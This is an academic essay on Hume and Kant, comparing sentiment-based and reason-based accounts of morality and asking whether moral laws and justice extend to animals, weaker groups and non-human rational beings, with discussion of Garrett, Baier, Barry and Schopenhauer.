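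The general point of view may take in the horse as well. When Hume lists the differences we disregard, he mentions acquaintances and strangers, countrymen and foreigners, but not species. Michael-John Turp, in *Hume, Humans and Animals* (2020), argues that corrected sympathy may properly extend to animals, in which case Hume has no reason to exclude them as objects of moral concern. Hume's reason for correcting our sympathy applies here too, because a man who grew up among horses and a man who has never been near one would disagree about the smith if each relied on his own feelings. And if we have to consider those who have dealings with the smith, they surely include the horse that pulls his cart.

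This correction has a limit. We may feel little for a creature as unlike us as a crab even when we are sure it is in pain, and we can correct for this as we do for distance. But we are also less sure that it *is* in pain, because our evidence is its likeness to us, and changing our point of view will not supply the missing evidence. We cannot sympathize at all with the visitor from another planet, who has no feelings to communicate.

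### Having moral value and being owed consideration

Don Garrett (2020) explains why Hume's moral theory, though it is about virtue, does not leave out creatures with few virtues or none. In *Descobrindo o valor humeano na humanidade humeana*, a Portuguese translation of an essay on the value of humanity, he works out what Hume would have said on this subject, which Hume never discussed under that name. On Garrett's reading, nothing has value for Hume independently of feeling. Passions such as desire and love determine what is desirable or lovable, and the usually calmer feelings that Hume assigns to taste determine what is beautiful or virtuous. In both cases people develop shared standards for correcting their first reactions.

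Strictly speaking, then, moral value belongs to virtue, which a person has by being kind, honest, brave and so on. But we owe a being moral consideration, in Garrett's sense, if it is morally good to value that being. A newborn baby has few if any virtues, yet we owe it consideration because caring for it is a virtue in a parent.

Garrett thinks it hard to say whether animals have moral value for Hume. Hume says that we can conceive of a virtuous horse. He also thinks that animals can be kind, and he doesn't believe that virtue requires a kind of free will that they lack. But he mentions the virtuous horse along with a golden mountain, as an example of something we imagine by combining familiar ideas, so the example doesn't show that he thought such horses exist. We can settle whether we owe the horse consideration without knowing whether it has any virtues, because concern for creatures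 that feel is part of the virtue of humanity. Garrett concludes that we owe consideration, in principle, to every creature whose feelings are like ours, and none to anything unconnected with such creatures.

This is a convincing reading of Hume, but being owed consideration in Garrett's sense is not quite the same as having moral standing. Garrett says it can be a virtue to value skill in business, yet nobody thinks we can wrong a skill. The horse is different because a humane person wants it to be free of pain for the horse's own sake, and we approve of that desire when we approve of the virtue of humanity.

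How much consideration we owe others depends on how much concern we expect of a decent person, and Hume does not expect the same concern for everyone. He thinks our sense of duty follows the usual strength of our affections. We blame a man who cares only about his family, but we also blame one who puts a chance acquaintance before his own children. On this view, we owe a horse some consideration, but considerably less than we owe the people closest to us.

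### Why justice needs rough equals

Hume thinks that human society could not last if people relied only on affections as unequal as these. It also needs justice, by which he means mainly respect for property and the keeping of promises. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of our minds. Others can rob us of the advantages of our bodies, but they gain nothing by it. They can also carry off our possessions and enjoy them just as we did, and there are not enough possessions to satisfy everyone. Since each of us favours himself, his family and his friends, we are bound to fight over them. Our natural moral feelings are no remedy, because they reinforce our partiality.

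The remedy is a convention. I see that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone if you leave mine alone, and you see the same. Once each of us knows that the other sees this, we both begin to act accordingly. Hume compares us to two men rowing a boat, who pull together although neither has promised the other anything. The rule develops slowly as people learn what happens when they break it. In Hume's view, we can speak of property, rights and obligations only once the convention exists, so nobody has a right to his possessions before then.

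In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume tests this account by imagining different circumstances. If nature gave us everything we wanted, we would have no use for property, just as we don't divide up the air. If we all loved our neighbours as much as ourselves, we would not need boundary markers between our fields. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people may take what they need to survive when keeping the rules would no longer save most of them. A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he can seize, whoever owns it. If human beings were entirely solitary and self-sufficient, they would be incapable of justice. Hume concludes that the merit and obligation of justice come entirely from its usefulness, so if we make justice useless, we also suspend the obligation.

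Hume then imagines "a species of creatures, intermingled with men", who are rational but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks we would be bound by "the laws of humanity" to treat them gently. But we would not, "properly speaking", be under any restraint of justice toward them, and they could have no rights or property that held against us. Our relations with them could not be called a society, which "supposes a degree of equality". They would have to obey us and give up at once anything we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

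The rowers show why. Each man pulls because the boat won't go straight unless they both do. If one could row well alone, and the other could neither help nor hinder him, the first would have no reason to make an arrangement. In the same way, I give up the chance to take your goods in return for the safety of my own. If you could never threaten mine, I would gain nothing by giving up that chance.

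The creatures in Hume's example are rational, and can presumably follow an argument about property and see that we are robbing them, but this gives them no rights. Clarke's eternal fitnesses, by contrast, would have bound them and us alike. The feelingless visitor might be better protected. If it were strong enough to take our things, we would have a motive to make a convention with it, even though we could not sympathise with it. But it would also have to want something, and on Hume's theory it is doubtful whether it could, because, as Garrett points out, Hume thinks that only a being with passions can be moved to act.

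### Animals, American Indians and women

After describing the imaginary creatures, Hume applies the description to three real cases. He says that it is "plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", and leaves it to others to decide how far animals have reason. In the *Treatise* he had been sure that they reason, but he need not settle the question here, because having reason would not improve their position.

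Hume says that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" in America tempted the Europeans to imagine that they owed the Indians no justice, and led them to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The words "tempted" and "imagine" imply that the Europeans were mistaken. Hume calls the Indians barbarous and the Europeans superior, but he doesn't think the gap was wide enough to cancel justice. Even if it had been, the Europeans would still have owed the Indians humane treatment, which they did not give.

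Hume adds that in many nations men have reduced women to a similar slavery and made them incapable of owning property. Men acting together are strong enough to maintain "this severe tyranny" anywhere, but women are usually able to break up the men's alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and share in the rights of society. Hume clearly disapproves of the tyranny, but in his account women escape it because they have a kind of power over men, and he does not say what would happen if their charms failed.

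### Are the powerless left without rights?

According to Zagorac, the usual objection is that Hume denies the protection of justice to those who need it most. Readers have suggested many groups he might exclude besides animals, including children, people with disabilities and future generations. Zagorac also reports the philosopher Brian Barry's case of a species with far better technology than ours arriving on Earth. On Hume's account, justice would require nothing of this species in its dealings with us. Yet most of us would think it was treating us unjustly if it took our homes, however powerful its weapons were.

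Barry also suggests a more favourable reading of Hume's theory in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of his *Theories of Justice* (1989). He says that it has impressive power as an account of when moral restraints will *in fact* be effective. It explains why armies have killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers came close to exterminating the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why human beings have treated other animals as they have. But Hume cannot have meant only to predict how people behave. He says that the *obligation* of justice lapses when justice becomes useless, so a master who took everything the creatures had would be doing them no injustice. His wording might seem purely descriptive because, when he writes that "we should be bound" to be gentle and "should not" be under any restraint of justice, "should" means "would".

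A second way to limit the damage is to argue that hardly anyone is as weak as Hume's creatures. According to Zagorac, Arthur Kuflik suggests in *Hume on Justice to Animals, Indians and Women* (1998) that what Hume's animals cannot offer is *effective* resistance. Hume must mean something like this, because horses kick and dogs bite. On this reading, we must be able to ignore the creatures' resistance altogether, not just usually overcome it, and few human groups have ever been able to ignore another's resistance. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, notes that even severely oppressed people can show their resentment through anger, violence, theft or, at the extreme, suicide. Zagorac adds that Simon Hope takes Hume's word "species" to rule out such great inequality among human beings.

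This explains why Hume thought the Europeans were wrong about the Indians. It also has some support in his remark that the power he is describing is "firmly established in nature", which a temporary lead in firearms is not. But it gives the wrong reason for respecting people's rights, because it implies that the reason a conqueror must not rob his neighbours is that they are not yet helpless enough. It also doesn't protect animals, or Barry's human beings faced with a permanently superior species.

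### Rights as a gift

Annette Baier's reading goes further, because it allows that the powerless might have rights. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that Hume had not made equality a condition of justice in the *Treatise*. Baier thinks he added it later because he had been thinking about men and women. In the *Treatise* he had explained why society imposes stricter rules of chastity on women than on men, and it was natural to wonder afterwards whether women could have been parties to a convention that burdened them this way. The imaginary creatures are in a similar position, since they can obey, give up their possessions and resent having to do so, but have no say in the rules.

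Hume seems to assume that rules can't protect creatures who have no say in them. Baier objects that children don't make laws either, but the laws adults agree on can benefit them and give them rights. She therefore proposes reading Hume charitably, as saying that conventions made by the strong *cannot be depended on* to protect the weak. Taylor reads the passage similarly. We may assign rights to such creatures, but they cannot claim them, so one of us would have to complain on their behalf.

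Baier is right that Hume's theory allows animals to have rights. If rights come from conventions, and people can make what conventions they like, they can make one that protects horses. Nothing in the nature of a right prevents this, just as a baby's inability to sue doesn't prevent it from inheriting a house. This view is harder to find in what Hume wrote. He says that his imagined creatures *could not* possess any right or property against us, which is stronger than saying that they might not get any.

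Even on the charitable reading, the creatures would have rights only for as long as we chose, whereas the rest of us have rights because others benefit from coming to terms with us. Hume says that the creatures would hold their possessions by our permission, and a law that we could repeal whenever we liked would still be a sort of permission. Children are a poor comparison in this respect because they have parents who love them and help make the rules, and most of them will one day be able to speak for themselves.

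### Whether humanity binds as firmly as justice

If humanity protected the weak as well as justice would, it might not matter that they had no rights. Hume gives this reply some support. He writes of the "laws" of humanity and says we would be "bound" by them. Zagorac acknowledges that Hume also treats some kindnesses as duties, such as a father's care for his children and the help that the rich owe to people in need. And we condemn cruelty at least as severely as theft. Someone who tortured one of the creatures for fun would seem to us much worse than someone who stole a neighbour's apple.

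Zagorac argues that humanity is still not enough. It extends to all creatures that feel, but it seldom leads people to act for anyone outside their own circle, and even within that circle it leaves them free to do more or less as they please. People also act unjustly, but self-interest gives them a reason not to. A shopkeeper who feels nothing for his customers still has good reason not to cheat them, because he needs them to come back and pay their bills. We have no such reason when we deal with creatures who can do nothing to us, and if our kindness runs out, they have no other protection. Hume's remark about the Indians supports this, since the Europeans who believed they had nothing to fear abandoned humanity along with justice.

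Humanity also protects the creatures less than justice would, even when people are very humane. Hume says the creatures must give up *whatever* we covet, so gentle usage does not include leaving them their possessions. Suppose one of them has built a hut and we want the timber. A humane person would not drive the creature out into the snow, but might take its hut and give it a warm shed instead. If the creature had a right to the hut, it could refuse the exchange.

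Benevolence and justice also work differently. As Taylor explains, Hume compares the happiness that benevolence produces to a wall, to which each good deed adds a stone, and justice to a vault, which stands only if all the stones stay in place. A judge who takes money from a poor man and gives it to a rich one may do harm in that case, but people could not rely on the rules if judges made exceptions whenever it seemed kind. Someone acting from humanity considers what would do the most good in the case at hand, so creatures protected only by humanity lack the security that comes from a rule.

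Zagorac's best argument comes from a story by Michael Ridge. Space travellers find a planet whose rational inhabitants face an ecological disaster. The travellers can move them to another planet, where they would live just as well. The inhabitants understand the danger and the offer, and refuse to go. The travellers take them anyway, believing it is for the inhabitants' own good. The travellers have acted from humanity and may have saved everyone's lives. But they have overruled rational beings about where and how to live, and humanity alone gives no reason to object to that. The objection comes from what Quinn called the morality of respect. Hume's rules of justice give people some protection against such interference, since owners may use their property foolishly, but those rules don't protect his weak rational creatures.

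So the duty to treat creatures humanely may forbid cruelty as firmly as justice forbids theft, but it doesn't protect a creature's possessions or choices. A rational creature would lose a great deal without that protection, while a dog may lose little, since it mostly needs food, company and freedom from pain.

Hume could have given a better reply by applying the general point of view to the rules of justice. He says that these rules would be "totally useless" between us and the creatures, because "no inconvenience ever results" from our power over them. He can only mean no inconvenience to *us*, since the rules would be extremely useful to the creatures. In the *Treatise*, Hume holds that people set up the rules out of self-interest, but come to approve of them out of sympathy with everyone the rules affect. Self-interest would never lead us to start a convention for the creatures' benefit.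 But someone who judged our existing rules from the general point of view would have to sympathise with the creature whose hut we took, and would disapprove of rules that let us take it.

This goes beyond anything Hume wrote. When he describes how justice spreads from families to whole societies and then to relations between societies, each extension brings "mutual convenience and advantage" to those involved. But on his theory we can say that people who could easily give the creatures rights, and refuse to, have a defect of character, though not that the creatures already had rights which we were violating. This may seem unsatisfactory, but Hume says the same of the strong, who also have no rights until a convention secures them.

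## Kant's argument that the moral law binds every rational being

In his letter to Hutcheson, Hume reluctantly accepted that a morality of sentiment concerns only human life, whereas a morality of reason would be the same for all rational beings. Kant saw much the same alternatives, but in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he started from the conviction that moral laws hold for every rational being, and concluded that they can't come from sentiment or anything else that belongs only to human beings.

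He gives the argument several times, in slightly different words. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A moral law obliges us with absolute necessity, whatever we happen to want or feel.
2. Facts about human nature and human circumstances are not necessary in this way. We learn them from experience, and they might have been different.
3. So moral obligation does not come from human nature or human circumstances.
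4. The only other place it could come from is reason itself.
5. A law that comes from reason alone holds for every being with reason and a will, and it holds for us only because we are such beings.

Kant defines the will as the ability to act on one's idea of a law. A stone falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of that law, while a woman who repays a loan because she believes debts ought to be paid is acting on a principle. *Maxim* is Kant's term for the principle a person acts on.

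To support the second step, Kant points out that we can demand complete honesty of a friend even if there has never yet been an honest friend. We could learn from observation only how friends have behaved so far. He also asks what right we would have to impose a rule on every rational being if that rule may hold only under the accidental conditions of human life.

Kant does not always make clear whether the claim about all rational beings is a conclusion of this argument or a premise. In the preface, he treats it as part of the ordinary idea of duty, which "everyone must admit". Hume did not admit it, and if it is only a premise, he has no reason to. Later Kant argues that because duty is unconditionally necessary, it must hold for all rational beings. This version gives Hume an argument to answer, because he too thinks lying is wrong even when someone wants to lie.

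### The command not to lie

In the preface, Kant gives the example of the command not to lie, which he says binds all rational beings, not only humans. To see why, suppose I ask a neighbour for a loan and promise to repay it next month, knowing that I won't be able to. Someone might advise me against this because the neighbour will stop trusting me after finding out. Kant calls such a command *hypothetical* because it depends on something I want. If I am about to emigrate and don't care what the neighbour thinks of me, the advice no longer applies.

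But it would still be wrong to make the promise. The moral command is therefore *categorical*, meaning that it does not depend on any aim I could give up, on my liking the neighbour, or on my being someone who feels bad about lying.

Now suppose the borrower is our visitor who has no feelings. If the reason not to lie were that lying makes people feel ashamed, it would not apply to the visitor. But Kant thinks we already set aside every reason that depends on feelings when we explained why I must not lie, so any reason that remains for me applies to the visitor too.

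He also offers a test that the visitor could apply. Suppose my maxim is to borrow money on a false promise whenever I need it. I ask whether I could will this as a universal law that everyone follows. If everyone followed it, nobody would believe such promises, and I could not get money by making one. So I can't will both that I borrow in this way and that everyone else does. This reasoning involves the concepts of borrowing, promising and believing, but not the concept of being human.

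Kant's argument against false promises assumes that rational beings can deceive each other. If the members of some species could read one another's minds, none of them could get a loan by a false promise, and they would have no use for a rule against it. His argument against unhelpfulness has a similar limit. He argues that a prosperous man can't will that nobody ever help anyone, because he may one day need help himself. A rational being that could never need help might will this without conflict. So the same law can hold for all rational beings without giving them all the same duties. Kant allows for this to some extent, since he says that we need experience to judge where moral laws apply. But he should have said that the *principle* behind the command not to lie holds for every rational being, and left open whether each of them has any occasion to obey the command.

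### Why God has no duties

Kant holds that the moral law applies to every rational being, including God. It is an imperative only for beings who might not follow it. Human beings often see what they ought to do but want to do something else, so the law appears to them as a command. A perfectly good will such as God's, which Kant also calls a holy will, has no such conflicting desires. It does what the law requires by its own nature, so "ought" does not apply to it.

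Kant holds that the moral law applies to every rational being, but is a command only for those who can fail to follow it. Similarly, seven and five make twelve for everyone, but only people who can make mistakes need to be told to check their sums.

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that the moral law is not limited to human beings or even to finite ones, but "even includes the Infinite Being". The law holds for God, but his holiness puts him above obligation and duty, which exist only where a will needs some constraint. Strictly speaking, then, the moral law holds for all rational beings but obliges only the imperfect ones.

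Kant does not exempt God from the moral law, for two reasons. First, the law makes no reference to human needs or weaknesses, so it also applies to a being without them. Second, we need the law to call God good. In the *Groundwork* he says that we must compare even Jesus with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as holy. If we tried to derive morality from God's will instead, we would have to explain what makes that will perfect. Using moral ideas to explain this would make the argument circular, but without them we would be left with a powerful and vengeful being who desires glory and domination.

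This lets Kant answer the question Hume raised in his letter to Hutcheson about what we mean when we call God good. We mean that God's will never conflicts with the moral law. Kant doesn't need to suppose that God feels anything. Some people, he says, need others to be happy because they have a sympathetic disposition, but we can't assume that every rational being has this need, least of all God. Hume had similar doubts, but he took them to show that God may not share our morality, whereas Kant takes them to show that morality can't rest on sympathy.

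Kant is describing what a will would have to be like to be holy, not predicting how a mind we have never observed will behave. Hume's objection that we can't prove moral truths would move such a mind therefore doesn't count against Kant's account. For the same reason, the account gives us no evidence that a holy will exists.

### Kant against moral feeling

Kant had once been more sympathetic to the view he was now rejecting. J. G. Herder, who attended Kant's lectures in the early 1760s, recorded him as saying that the sole moral rule is to act according to your moral feeling (Frazer 2017, *Interdisciplinary before the Disciplines*). Frazer concludes that Kant was then a firm supporter of sentimentalism, but Walschots (2017), in *Hutcheson and Kant*, thinks he was interested but never fully convinced. In a 1762 essay, Kant complained that the rule "perform the most perfect action in your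 power" gives no definite duties by itself. To apply it, we also need a way to tell which actions are good, and Kant thought feeling might provide this. He praised Hutcheson and others for providing a starting point, but concluded that it was still undecided whether feeling or cognition settles the first principles of morality. Walschots seems to be right, since the essay is tentative and Kant's own writing is better evidence than a student's notes.

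By 1770 Kant had decided that moral concepts come from the understanding and not from feeling. In the *Groundwork* he makes several objections to moral feeling as a basis for morality, but he still ranks it above self-interest, because people who appeal to it at least admire virtue directly rather than for what it brings them.

Kant's first objection to basing morality on feeling is that feelings differ endlessly in degree, so they can't provide a uniform standard of good and evil, and nobody can judge for other people by his own feeling. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if duty rested on feeling, it would bind tender-hearted people more strongly than others.

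This objection is weaker than it looks. Hutcheson believed that all human beings have the same moral sense and approve of the same thing, benevolence. As Walschots explains, he attributed moral disagreements to education and custom, which lead us to associate different ideas with the same action. Hume's general point of view is meant to correct for differences in what we feel. Neither thought that each of us may simply consult his own feelings. Walschots suggests that Kant overlooked this because of how he classified the moral sense. For Kant, a sense such as sight tells us about objects, while a feeling of pleasure tells us only about the person who has it. He classed Hutcheson's moral sense as a feeling and concluded that its judgments were private.

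Kant's second objection, in the *Critique*, is that even if all finite rational beings took pleasure in exactly the same things, their agreement would be a matter of luck. He compares being compelled by such pleasures to yawning when we see other people yawn. We may be unable to help it, but it doesn't follow that we ought to do it.

Kant makes the point more vividly in his lectures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued there that if morality rested on feeling it would be arbitrary, because God could have made us so that vice gave us the calm pleasure that virtue is supposed to give us now. Timmermann points out in *Mrongovius II* that the notes of this lecture are those of a twenty-year-old student, are inconsistent in places, and break off in mid-sentence. But they come largely from the winter of 1784–85, just before the *Groundwork* appeared, and the argument fits what Kant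 published.

Hutcheson had argued that God could have made us approve of cruelty, and that God showed kindness by choosing not to. Kant thought this possibility was fatal to the moral sense theory, since if cruelty is wrong only because of how God made us, it might have been right.

Kant's last objection to the moral sense theory is that it reverses the order of feeling and judgment when it holds that we learn what is wrong from the pain we feel when we do it. A man tormented by having cheated a friend must already think that cheating was wrong, or he would have nothing to be tormented about. Kant says that someone must be "at least half honest" even to have an idea of such feelings. This is a good objection to basing morality on remorse, but it is less effective against Hume, because a spectator who sympathises with the cheated friend does not first have to believe that the cheat broke a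 duty.

### Could morality hold only for us?

A follower of Hume can agree that our moral standard might have been different and still hold that it is no less a standard for us. Suppose God had made people who enjoyed watching cruelty and called it a virtue. On this view, we can still say that their cruelty would be a vice, because we judge the imagined case by the sentiments we have, not by those we would have had.

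A follower of Hume can also question Kant's step from necessity to all rational beings. Kant says that a hypothetical command is not a law because we can always escape it by giving up the aim. But we can't escape a standard that applies to human beings in this way, because we can't give up being human. I can't escape it by ceasing to care either, since people who consider my false promise from the general point of view will disapprove of it however I feel. The rule against lying could therefore hold for me whatever I want, without holding for the visitor. Kant still needs to show that only a law for all rational beings can have this kind of authority.

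Frazer argues that the sentimentalists had a different goal. They wanted to describe the virtues of human beings, and they did not share the idea that a morality worthy of the name must bind every rational being. He also gives a moral reason for their choice, that life is short and human needs are pressing. This is a good reason to study human morality first, but it does not show that there is no wider morality. Nor would it help us if the visitor arrived and asked why it should keep its promises.

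Kant's strongest reason for wanting morality to rest on more than human feeling concerns human beings themselves. He says a principle based on human feelings and tendencies could never direct us to act against *all* of them. Hume can explain why one heartless man ought not to lie, since the rest of us disapprove of it. But suppose that everyone came to approve of cheating foreigners. We and these people could condemn each other, each by our own sentiments, and Hume has no further standard to settle the matter unless they have made a mistake about the facts or failed to take up the general point of view. Kant thinks the cheats would be wrong by a standard that their own reason supplies, which would give him an advantage over Hume if he could show that such a standard exists.

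### From freedom to the moral law

Kant admits that the first two parts of the *Groundwork* show only what morality must be like if it is not an illusion. In the third part, he tries to prove that it is not an illusion, starting from freedom.

Kant defines a free will as one that can act without outside causes determining what it does. He argues that a will acting at random would not be a will at all, so a free will must follow a law it gives itself, which he calls *autonomy*. He equates autonomy with acting only on maxims that could be universal laws, and concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same.

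Kant then has to show that rational beings are free. He argues that a rational being must act "under the idea of freedom", and that the laws of freedom hold for such a being just as if it were really free. He does not claim to prove its freedom as a fact about the world. A juror deciding whether the accused is guilty can't think that she is about to convict him only because she missed lunch and still regard this as her judgment of the evidence. She must either look at the evidence again or stop thinking of it as a judgment. Kant holds that the same is true of anyone who decides what to do. Since this depends only on having reason and a will, it applies to the visitor as much as to the juror.

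The comparison supports part of Kant's argument. When we deliberate, we have to treat the decision as ours to make. But a burglar choosing between two houses does this too, and that doesn't seem to commit him to morality.

Kant himself also worries that his argument is circular, because he seems to have said that we are free because we are under moral laws, and under moral laws because we are free. He answers that we must think of ourselves from two standpoints. As part of the world we perceive with our senses, we act from desires that have natural causes. As beings who reason, we belong to what he calls the world of understanding, where we are independent of such causes. If we belonged only to the world of understanding, we would always follow the moral law, but because we belong to both worlds, we experience it as an "ought". He adds that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning,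 wishes he were honest and kind when shown examples of these qualities.

Some readers take Kant's two worlds literally, and others take them as two ways of thinking about the same actions. On either reading, it is hard to see why someone who doubts that morality binds him should identify with the standpoint from which it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* says the argument does not seem to answer people who want proof that moral requirements really bind us, though it notes Kant may not have been writing mainly for them. The scoundrel's wish doesn't help much, since Hume would say it comes from sentiment.

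### The fact of reason

Three years later, in the *Critique*, Kant reverses the order. He now says that we are directly conscious of the moral law and discover from it that we are free. We can't start from freedom, because we are not directly conscious of it and can't learn of it from experience.

Kant imagines a man who says that he can't resist his lust when he has the opportunity. If he were to be hanged outside the house as soon as he had satisfied it, he would surely admit that he could resist. Kant then supposes that the man's ruler orders him, on pain of the same death, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he *could*. In the first case, one desire, the love of life, outweighs another. In the second, the man sees that he could act against even his love of life, and he knows this only because he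 sees that he ought to.

Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason". He means that it forces itself on us even though we can't derive it from anything we knew before. We don't observe it in ourselves as we observe that we are hungry, since that would make it one more fact about human nature. Kant is more candid here than in his earlier argument, but he offers less to someone who denies being conscious of the law, since he only asserts that they are conscious of it.

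Most people, however, would answer Kant's question about the false evidence as he expects, but this does not tell us whether they are answering from reason or from feeling. Hume thought that moral sentiments are often so calm that we mistake them for thoughts. A man brought up to hate treachery, who felt strong disapproval at the idea of betraying an honourable man, might well report that he simply *saw* that he must not do it. Kant can reply that the man is conscious of an obligation that would remain even if the feeling went away. But to show that the obligation also holds for the visitor, Kant needs to know that its source is reason, and the man's certainty can't establish that.

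### Is a lawful will a moral will?

Kant moves very quickly from the claim that every rational will must obey some law that holds for all rational beings to the claim that this law is the categorical imperative, and the second claim may not follow from the first. He argues that an unconditional command can't depend on any particular aim. Once all aims are set aside, he says, a maxim has nothing to conform to except the universality of law itself. So the command must be to act only on a maxim that you can will to become a universal law.

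Critics find a gap in Kant's argument between two requirements. The first, to conform to whatever laws hold for all rational beings, gives almost no guidance until we know what those laws are. The second, to act only in ways that you could will everyone else to act, rules out a great deal, including false promises.

A consistent egoist holds that every rational being should do whatever benefits itself most. His principle is universal in form, and he doesn't make an exception of himself. When someone cheats him, he is annoyed, as he would be at bad weather, but he doesn't say the cheat did anything wrong. Kant can point out that the egoist would not want everybody to act on this principle, because he would lose by it. The egoist can agree, and ask why he should act only on principles he would want others to act on.

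Kant's best reply is that the egoist's aim of personal advantage comes from his natural desires, so his law comes from nature and not from his own will. But the egoist may say that he has thought about his desires and freely decided to follow them. To answer this, Kant would have to show that a person wills freely only when he sets aside every such aim in choosing his principle, and this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

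The chapter *Schopenhauer* attributes a more sweeping version of the criticism to Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), a German philosopher who admired Kant but rejected much of his ethics. On this account, he thought that reason demands only consistency, which is compatible with any content, and that morality rests on compassion. Schopenhauer's claim about reason goes too far if Kant's test works at all, since the test excludes some maxims, though perhaps not many. Allen Wood says in a note to his translation of Kant that, apart from the duty to help others, the test can only disqualify particular maxims and can't establish a positive duty such as keeping promises. Kant derives further duties from a separate claim, that rational beings are ends in themselves.

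### Schopenhauer's angels

Schopenhauer also objected to talk of "rational beings" in general. We know reason only as a property of human beings, he argued, so we have no right to imagine it outside our species, let alone to lay down laws for imaginary creatures that have it. He compared speaking of rational beings other than humans to speaking of heavy beings other than bodies. In a passage that Frazer quotes, he suspected that Kant was thinking of "the dear little angels".

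This resembles the demand for experience in Hume's letter, but it goes further. Hume asked how we could know what superior beings feel. He had no difficulty with the idea of a rational being that was not human. Since he thought that dogs reason, he would have rejected Schopenhauer's claim that only humans do.

A Kantian can answer that the law is conditional. If something has reason and a will, the law holds for it, and this may be true even if there are no angels. The idea of a rational being also doesn't have to include every feature of human beings, the only examples we know. Someone who had seen only wooden chairs could still understand what a stone chair would be, because he knows what a chair is for. Kant likewise explains a will by its ability to act on an idea of a law, not by the kind of body it comes with. Frazer, who defends the sentimentalists, also thinks they need not accept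 Schopenhauer's objection. The idea of a rational being as such may make sense, even if the sentimentalists had no interest in writing a morality for it.

Schopenhauer has a better objection, which is that removing everything peculiarly human from our idea of reason may remove something reason needs. Perhaps a will has to want something, even if not what humans want, and a being with no needs or feelings would never have any reason to act. If so, Kant's law would still hold for many possible creatures with needs and feelings, including some quite unlike us, but neither a holy will without wants nor the kind of visitor we have imagined could exist. Kant thinks that reason can move a being to act without any prior desire, though he admits in the *Groundwork* that nobody can explain how.

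The Kantian can also answer that we don't learn what reason requires by studying the creatures that have it. Only human beings have taught us arithmetic, but we don't conclude that seven and five make twelve only for humans. If the visitor got eleven, we would look for its mistake. If moral reasoning is like arithmetic, it doesn't matter that we have met only one species that does it, and we can say that the visitor ought to keep its promises without knowing anything about its feelings. But Hume argued that moral reasoning is not like arithmetic, because reason can establish every fact about a murder without condemning it. To rule out a morality that binds only humans, Kant needs to prove that reason alone gives us the moral law. He attempted this proof in the *Groundwork* but did not rely on it in the *Critique*.

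## Why Kant holds that rational nature commands respect

Kant thinks that the moral law binds every rational being, and that it protects those same beings because "Rational nature exists as end in itself". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The rule of medical confidentiality, for example, binds doctors but protects patients, most of whom aren't doctors. Kant therefore needs a further argument for the second claim, and philosophers disagree about what that argument is and whether it works.

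### Persons and things

An end is whatever we act for the sake of, and most of our ends matter only because we want them. If I want to play the violin, I have a reason to buy one, but someone who dislikes music has no such reason. In the second part of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that ends like these can support only hypothetical commands. A categorical command would need something with *absolute* worth, meaning worth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

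Kant identifies what has absolute worth by elimination. He rules out the objects of our desires, since a violin would be worthless if nobody wanted music. He also rules out the desires themselves, because he thinks every rational being would wish to be free of them, though he later wrote that natural desires are good in themselves. Natural beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and Kant calls them *things*. That leaves rational beings, whom he calls *persons*. Their nature marks them out as ends in themselves, which nobody may use merely as a means.

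Kant derives from this the *formula of humanity*, the principle that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" means the rational capacity to set ends for oneself, so a rational being from another planet would have it too.

The formula allows us to use people as means, but not merely as means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a passenger uses a taxi driver to get across town much as a rider uses a horse. But the driver has chosen this work and can agree to the fare. The borrower who makes a false promise uses his neighbour merely as a means. The neighbour might agree to lend the money, or even to give it away, but he can't agree to the borrower's plan, which works only if he doesn't know about it. The formula also requires us to help people. If others really are ends for me, Kant says, then as far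 as possible their ends must be mine too.

By Wood's count, Kant bases fifteen of the ethical duties he later listed on this formula, and only the duty to help others on the test of universal law.

The argument by elimination is too weak to support all this. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, points out that Kant leaves out the two things he counts as good in themselves, happiness and a good will. Kant also classes animals as things simply because they lack reason, which assumes that reason is what matters, the point at issue. And elimination shows at most that if there is a categorical imperative, rational beings have absolute worth.

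Kant adds a second argument in two sentences. He argues that each of us necessarily thinks of his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so too, on the same rational ground. But he says in a footnote that this is only a postulate for now, and that he will give the grounds in the third part of the book.

### Price and dignity

Kant asks us to imagine all rational beings living under common laws that each of them both makes and obeys, an ideal he calls the *kingdom of ends*. God would be its head rather than an ordinary member, because he needs nothing and is subject to nobody else's will. Everyone else is like a citizen in a democracy, who must obey the laws but also helps make them.

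In the kingdom of ends, everything has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if we can replace it with an equivalent. If you break my umbrella, you can buy me another one. Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price, and that wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", because we enjoy them even when we don't need them. Something with dignity has no equivalent. If you kill my sister, you can't make up for it by finding someone to replace her.

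Dignity doesn't depend on merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this with Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. I may respect you for how well you do a job, and so respect you as a researcher but not as a teacher. I may also respect you because of what you are, as a judge respects a defendant's right to speak even if the defendant is an obvious scoundrel. Kant's formula requires the second kind, which we owe to everyone equally.

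It may still seem that dignity is just a very high price. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, argues that it is not, because the value of a person is infinite. The argument has two premises:

1. No possible thing is worth more than a person.
2. For any finite amount of value, there could be a thing worth more than that.

If a person had finite value, then by the second premise something could be worth more, which the first premise rules out. So a person's value isn't finite. Walden supports the second premise by pointing out that we can always imagine improving a valuable thing. For example, a medicine that cures one terrible disease would be worth more if it cured two, or if there were a dozen doses of it.

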